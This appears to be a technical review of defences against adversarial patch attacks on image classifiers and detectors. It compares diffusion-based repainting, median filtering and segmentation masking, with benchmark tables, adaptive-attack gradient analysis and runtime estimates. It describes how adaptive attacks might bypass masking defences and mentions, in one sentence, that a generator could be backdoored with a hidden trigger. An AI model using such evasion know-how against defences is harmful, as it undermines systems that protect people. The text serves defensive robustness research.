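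Repainting adds 5.1 points on clean images with both classifiers, which suggests that much of its benefit does not come from recovering what a patch covered. Under attack it adds an average of 5.1 points on Inception-v3 and 2.8 on Swin-S. DIFFender must be marking some ordinary parts of clean images as patches, and repainting repairs the holes that blanking would leave. Repainting may do the same under attack, where DIFFender deliberately extends the mask beyond the patch. DiffPAD also marks small regions in some clean images, and Fu and colleagues show examples in which inpainting restored them almost exactly.

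Wei and colleagues offer two other reasons for the improvement. A patch sometimes covers an important part of the object, and the long repainting process adds randomness that makes adaptive attacks harder. Randomness cannot be the main reason, because on Inception-v3 the gain is slightly larger against GDPA and RHDE, which were not adapted to the defence.

The smaller gain on Swin-S under attack fits a suggestion by Fu and colleagues that transformers cope better with a blanked region because they combine information from across the whole image. Convolutional networks depend more on local detail. In their tests, Segment and Complete, which blanks the patch, was the best existing method on a transformer, while Jedi, which fills it in, was the best on a convolutional network. Inpainting also added at most about two points in DiffPAD's ablation.

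Two other studies found that repainting mattered more. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) describes a defence that masks areas with unusually high variation between pixels and then fills them with a trained generator. Across ten patches, adding the generator improved top-3 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's top three predictions) by 16%. It also narrowed the gap between accuracy on attacked and unattacked images. This defence's masks may have covered more of the object than DIFFender's, which would leave more for the generator to restore.

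The other study, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), deals with models that label every pixel of an image. Its defence hides columns of the image and uses an inpainting model to fill them in, and better inpainting models gave much better results. A classifier can often name an object when a small part of it is missing, but a segmentation model has to label the missing part too. Inpainting should therefore matter more when the mask covers more of the image or the task requires a label for every pixel. It may also matter more for larger patches, since DIFFender's lead over Segment and Complete grows once patches cover more than 5% of the image.

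*PAD* (2024) argues that accurate localisation makes elaborate repainting unnecessary. Its defence finds patches without having been trained on them, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to sharpen the mask, and fills the masked area with black. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, its mean average precision for people across eleven detectors was 76.1%, compared with 56.2% for DIFFender. The two methods find patches in different ways, so the result does not measure the value of repainting, but it shows that a defence can do well without it.

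### Doubts about the comparison

The main comparison comes from the paper that introduced DIFFender, one of the methods tested. DIFFender's prompts were tuned on eight images attacked with AdvP, one of the attacks in the test, and smoothing had no equivalent advantage. The tuning explains only a small part of the gap, because DIFFender with empty prompts still scored 76.4% under AdvP and 66.8% under LaVAN on Inception-v3.

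Other researchers' results support the low scores for smoothing. The median filter did poorly against adaptive attacks in *Local Gradients Smoothing* and in the detector tests by Liu and colleagues. Neither group was connected with DIFFender, though both were presenting rival defences of their own. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) included smoothing and DIFFender among the baselines for a new detection method, which compares parts of an image with a database of known patches and uses a vision-language model to judge the matches. On the APRICOT photographs, smoothing, JPEG compression and Segment and Complete brought only modest improvements.

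Independent support for DIFFender's high scores is much weaker. Fu and colleagues copied the scores from Kang and colleagues, explaining that the method was not open-source, although Wei and colleagues now link to published code. Zheng and colleagues ran DIFFender themselves against patches that hide people from detectors and were not designed to evade the defence. It helped on average, but much less than local gradients smoothing did, and on the YOLOv7 detector it lowered average precision from 65.1% to 56.5%. Kang and colleagues had developed the method for classifiers, so the change of task may have hurt it, but its lead over simpler defences does not extend to every setting. Zheng and colleagues did not include a whole-image median filter in their benchmark.

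A more serious problem is that the adaptive attacks may not have been equally strong against every defence. BPDA assumes that the defence barely changes the image, which is nearly true of a small median filter but false of a defence that replaces the patch. Wei and colleagues made one adjustment to the attack for DIFFender. They used a straight-through estimator, which ignores the thresholding step when computing gradients and so lets the attacker learn something about how to avoid the mask.

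The results for local gradients smoothing give a reason to doubt that this was enough. It keeps 55.5% accuracy under AdvP on Inception-v3 in the DIFFender comparison, but Chiang and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 14% or less, with smaller patches, by computing gradients through the defence. The attack in the comparison was evidently far from the strongest possible against local gradients smoothing, and the same may be true for DIFFender. However, Zheng and colleagues found defences with complex or random components relatively hard to bypass, which is some evidence against this doubt.

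Testing with too weak an attack would mostly exaggerate the gap. Under AdvP on Inception-v3, a stronger attack could lower smoothing's score by at most 1.2 points, but DIFFender's by up to 88.3. It could therefore widen the 87.1-point gap only slightly.

DIFFender scores 88.3% on Inception-v3 against an AdvP attack adapted to the defence, but only 53.5% against an RHDE attack that was not adapted to it. These results suggest a stronger test, in which the attacker runs RHDE's search directly on DIFFender and the classifier together. This would not require approximating any gradients, because RHDE needs only the model's output scores. Wei and colleagues report no such attack.

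## Weaknesses and running costs of reconstruction

DIFFender's large lead over smoothing comes from tests with patches covering 5% of the image, the only size Wei and colleagues used to tune its prompts. It performs much worse against larger patches and on unfamiliar kinds of image.

### Larger patches and infrared images

Wei and colleagues varied the size of AdvP patches on Inception-v3. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for each percentage of the image covered by the patch.

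| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jedi | 61.7 | 56.4 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
| Segment and Complete | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 60.9 | 34.8 |
| DIFFender | 86.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

The scores for 5% patches are the same as in the adaptive test, so the attacks were probably adaptive at every patch size. DIFFender handles patches smaller than those used for tuning well, but its accuracy falls by almost 32 points as patch size increases from 5% to 15%.

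Some of that loss may be unavoidable. A square patch covering 15% of a 299 × 299 image is about 116 pixels wide and can hide much of the object. Zheng and colleagues found that defences for object detectors were better at locating larger patches but worse at protecting the detector against them. Testing the classifier with harmless squares of the same sizes would show how much accuracy it loses from the hidden content alone.

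DISPATCH also does worse against larger patches. When Ma and colleagues raised the patch height from 0.2 to 0.3 of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, mAP on YOLOv3 dropped from 90.3% to a little over 60%, though it was below 10% without a defence.

DIFFender did worst on infrared images before Wei and colleagues adapted it. The next table gives the percentage of pedestrians that YOLOv3 missed in 128 images.

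| Defence | No attack | AIP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.8 | 83.6 | 78.9 |
| Original DIFFender | 42.2 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Infrared version without its extra prompt vector | 22.7 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Infrared version without its extra losses | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Full infrared version | 7.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

The original DIFFender caused 54 missed pedestrians in unattacked pictures, while smoothing caused one. Against AIP, the original DIFFender would reduce total misses only if more than about 53% of pictures carried a patch. For the full infrared version, that threshold is about 9%.

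The extra vector helped more with repainting than with finding the patch. Wei and colleagues suggest that the vector stops the generator from painting visible-light content into an infrared picture. The adaptation needed only a few pictures, but a defender has to realise that it is necessary.

Other reconstruction methods also depend on a suitable generator. Fu and colleagues switched to one trained on faces when they applied DiffPAD to face recognition, and Ma and colleagues assume the defender can train the generator on the detector's training data.

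### Why robustness is hard to measure

An attacker who wants to get past a defence that masks and repaints needs to know how each patch pixel affects the mask. For a single pixel x with estimated mask value M̂ and repainted value R, the output is (1 − M̂)x + M̂R. Leaving out the effects of neighbouring pixels, its derivative is

∂D/∂x = (1 − M̂) + M̂ · ∂R/∂x + (R − x) · ∂M̂/∂x

Inside the mask, M̂ is 1, so the first term is zero. The second is also zero if the inpainting ignores the hidden pixel. This leaves the attacker with only the last term, which describes how changing the pixel would change the mask. But a threshold makes this term zero almost everywhere. For example, if DIFFender marks positions with a difference above 0.3, lowering the difference from 0.6 to 0.5 brings the patch closer to escaping detection but leaves the mask unchanged.

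Plain BPDA, which Fu and colleagues used against DiffPAD, gives the attacker no information about the mask. The straight-through estimator that Wei and colleagues used against DIFFender avoids this problem.

Repeated denoising creates another difficulty. To compute an exact gradient through T steps, the attacker multiplies the effects of all of them:

∂L/∂x = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Tᵀ ∂L/∂z

where z is the final image and each matrix J describes how one step's output depends on its input. DiffPAD runs its network 40 times per image, 20 to find the patch and 20 to repaint it. If every step shrank the gradient by 10%, only 1.5% of it would remain after 40 steps, and if every step enlarged it by 10%, it would grow 45-fold. The attacker also has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step.

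Randomness in the reconstruction makes an attack slower to compute, because the attacker has to average gradients over several runs. Fu and colleagues measured 2.45 seconds per image for DiffPAD. At that speed, an attack with 100 iterations and 20 runs per iteration would take about 82 minutes per image, or 29 days for 512 images, not counting the time to compute gradients. Testers can run many images in parallel, but the computing time encourages them to use approximate gradients and few images.

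A score from a single run can also make a randomised defence look safer than it is on video. If the defence handles a patched scene correctly 90% of the time, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of at least one error over ten frames is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Work on whole-image perturbations gives some idea of what more thorough attacks can do. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier similar in purpose to DiffPure that needs only 29 denoising steps, few enough to compute full gradients through the defence. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet when no pixel value could change by more than 4 steps out of 255. This was about two points above the previous best, but the purifier still failed on more than half of the images, even though the changes were faint. These results do not carry over directly to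 patches or to defences that first locate the patch.

The papers introducing the patch defences DIFFender, DiffPAD and DISPATCH each designed their own adaptive tests. Zheng and colleagues tested DIFFender independently and found it less vulnerable to adaptive attacks than NutNet, which they attribute to the randomness of the diffusion model. But they copied the adaptive attack from the original DIFFender paper, as they explain in their supplement, so their result supports the original finding without showing whether a different attack would work better. They did design new attacks for several other defences, including PAD and local gradients smoothing.

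### The 2025 benchmark for object detectors

Zheng and colleagues presented a benchmark at ICCV that used 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They applied each type to 1,000 pictures, which gave 94,000 attacked images. The main ranking covers patches that hide people and were not designed to evade any defence. The table gives average precision for people as a percentage, averaged over the detectors.

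| Defence | How it finds the patch | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | autoencoder trained to rebuild only clean content | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| PAD | comparison of regions, refined by a segmentation model | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| Local gradients smoothing | sharp brightness changes | 71.6 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial YOLO | detector with an added "patch" class | 63.1 | 92.7 |
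| Segment and Complete | trained segmenter | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | high entropy | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | unusually strong internal features | 56.7 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | differences between diffusion estimates | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| None | | 30.7 | 92.7 |

DIFFender scores lowest on attacked images and, by less than 0.1 points, on clean images. However, its published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it from the paper. Errors in the rebuilt parts could have lowered its scores.

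DIFFender's main problem here seems to be finding the patch. For the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the overlap between its masks and the true patches never exceeded 14%. NutNet, which ranked first, also uses a generative model to find the patch, but fills the region with plain grey instead of repainting it.

Zheng and colleagues did not test local gradients smoothing in its original form. They argue that smoothing cannot remove patches made with a total-variation penalty, so they kept the method's rule for locating the patch and filled the region as they did for other defences. The method's lead over DIFFender is therefore not evidence that smoothing works better than reconstruction. In a separate comparison of black filling, grey filling and inpainting, black did better than grey and inpainting gave mixed results, but the choice made little difference overall.

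Natural-looking patches were harder to defend against. GNAP patches, made with an image generator, looked like dogs, and DM-NAP patches, made with Stable Diffusion, looked like a Pomeranian. T-SEA optimises a pattern to work on several detectors, and AdvPatch is the attack of Thys and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to average precision.

| Attack | Score with no defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet | Segment and Complete | DIFFender |
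|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The improvements against GNAP and DM-NAP are small partly because these attacks are weak and leave less accuracy to recover. But DIFFender made the detectors worse under GNAP, by about as much as it did on clean images, so it probably damaged the images in the same way and did little to remove the patch's effect. DIFFender may be less effective against DM-NAP because Stable Diffusion produces the patch, and a defence that uses the same family of generators is unlikely to flag it as unnatural.

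Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking and noisy patches contained about the same amount of high-frequency detail. This counts against an earlier suggestion that natural-looking patches escape defences because their fine detail resembles the surroundings. When they compared the patches using the features of an image-recognition network, the noisy patches were mostly close to one another and the natural-looking ones were farther away. A defence that has learned what typical patches look like may therefore not recognise the natural-looking ones.

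Two other results support this explanation. Some patches from the TC-EGA attack did not look natural but were also unlike the other patches, and they too got past NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO. Retraining NAPGuard on a wider range of patches raised its average precision under DM-NAP from 71.4% to 85.7%.

The finding concerns how defences recognise a patch. It does not show whether a median filter can disrupt one, because two patches with equal amounts of fine detail may depend on that detail to different degrees.

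### Time per image

These timings, in seconds per image, come from tests on Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are graphics processors for data centres.

| Defence | Image size | Processor | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 256 × 256 | A100 | 0.27 | Fu and colleagues |
| Jedi | 256 × 256 | A100 | 0.32 | Fu and colleagues |
| DiffPAD | 256 × 256 | A100 | 2.45 | Fu and colleagues |
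| DiffPure | 256 × 256 | A100 | 8.59 | Fu and colleagues |
| DiffPure | 256 × 256 | H100 | 4.13 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD | 256 × 256 | H100 | 1.08 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DISPATCH, 5 steps | 512 × 512 | A100 | 0.32 | Ma and colleagues |
| DISPATCH, 50 steps | 512 × 512 | A100 | 3.16 | Ma and colleagues |

Timings from different papers are only roughly comparable. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Segment and Complete took a sixth of the time that Fu and colleagues report, although the benchmark used larger images. PAD took over a minute in the tests by Ma and colleagues, about twice as long as in the benchmark.

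None of these comparisons includes a median filter, but the computation it needs is easy to estimate. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values, and finding the median of nine numbers takes as few as 19 comparisons. A 3 × 3 filter therefore needs about 3.7 million comparisons, which should take an ordinary processor a few milliseconds. One run of a diffusion network takes many billions of operations.

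A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4.4 metres in the 0.32 seconds that DISPATCH takes, and 34 metres in the 2.45 seconds that DiffPAD takes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that DISPATCH may be too slow for self-driving cars and recommend it for reviewing recorded video. When they replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a lighter network that fills in hidden parts of an image, mAP fell by only about 1%, so faster versions may be possible.

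DIFFender saves time by inpainting only when it has found a patch. If finding the patch takes t₁ seconds, inpainting takes t₂ and a share r of all images goes on to inpainting, the average time is

t = t₁ + r · t₂

Wei and colleagues do not give timings in seconds, but the DISPATCH results allow a rough estimate. In DISPATCH, each extra denoising step adds about 0.06 seconds for two images processed in parallel. At that speed, DIFFender's three pairs of one-step estimates would take about 0.2 seconds, and 50 steps of inpainting could take up to 3.2 seconds.

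False alarms limit the saving. With repainting switched off, DIFFender caused Inception-v3 to misclassify 13.7% of the clean images it had originally got right. Blanking can cause an error only if DIFFender has marked part of the image, so it must have marked at least 13.7% of those images. With r at 14%, the average time would be about 0.65 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds if every image were inpainted. The slowest images would still take 3.4 seconds, which matters if the system has to react in time to every frame. An attacker could also slow the system down by keeping a patch in view.

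### Invented and erased objects

Inpainting produces plausible content, which may differ from what was behind the patch. When Fu and colleagues ran DiffPAD twice on an attacked photograph of a face, they got two different restorations. The classifier recognised the person in both, but at most one could have matched the hidden part of the face exactly.

The generator can also change the kind of object shown in the picture, which Nguyen and colleagues call purification error. When noise has removed enough of an image, denoising may produce a typical picture of a different class. Repainting a small area is less risky because the surroundings stay fixed, but the risk grows if the mask covers the part that distinguishes one object from another.

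A mask that covers a whole object can make it disappear. If a defence mistakes a distant pedestrian for a patch, the most plausible filling may be empty road. In an example from Ma and colleagues, regenerating the image in cells that were too large damaged a snowboard and a person's head and feet. Defences without a generator can erase people too. In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, PAD often mistook people for patches and masked them. Reconstruction can also hide the error by painting a realistic road where a black rectangle would show that something is missing.

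Both kinds of filling can lead to false detections. Zheng and colleagues tested patches designed to make detectors report people who were not there. DIFFender reduced the problem on five of the six detectors, but on SSD it raised average precision for these false people from 3.0% to 12.6%. Segment and Complete also raised the figure, to 7.0%, as did Zmask, to 12.0%. Neither generates new content, so the increase with DIFFender may not come from its generator painting people into the scene. Ma and colleagues found that some detectors mistook the black areas that PAD leaves for objects.

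Ma and colleagues suggest using DISPATCH when investigators search recorded video for a suspect. Investigators would then need to keep the original footage and check any detection against it, because a repainted area is not a record of what the camera captured. The generator also has to come from a trustworthy source. Ma and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with its training to plant a hidden trigger that makes it produce harmful content.

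### When a median filter is still reasonable

A median filter can erase a thin pole or a small sign, but it can't create a convincing new object, because it only copies nearby values. It also adds almost no delay. These advantages matter most on a small device that has to process every frame and cannot run a second network.

The filter is a reasonable choice there if the likely attacks are noisy patches made in advance for an undefended model. The defender should first measure how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean images from the actual camera, since the reduction varies widely between tasks.

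The filter is much harder to justify if an attacker can test patches against the finished system or use plain stickers and smooth shapes. A segmenter that blanks the patch is usually a better choice against optimised patches, provided it was trained on similar ones and the device can spare a few tenths of a second on a graphics processor.
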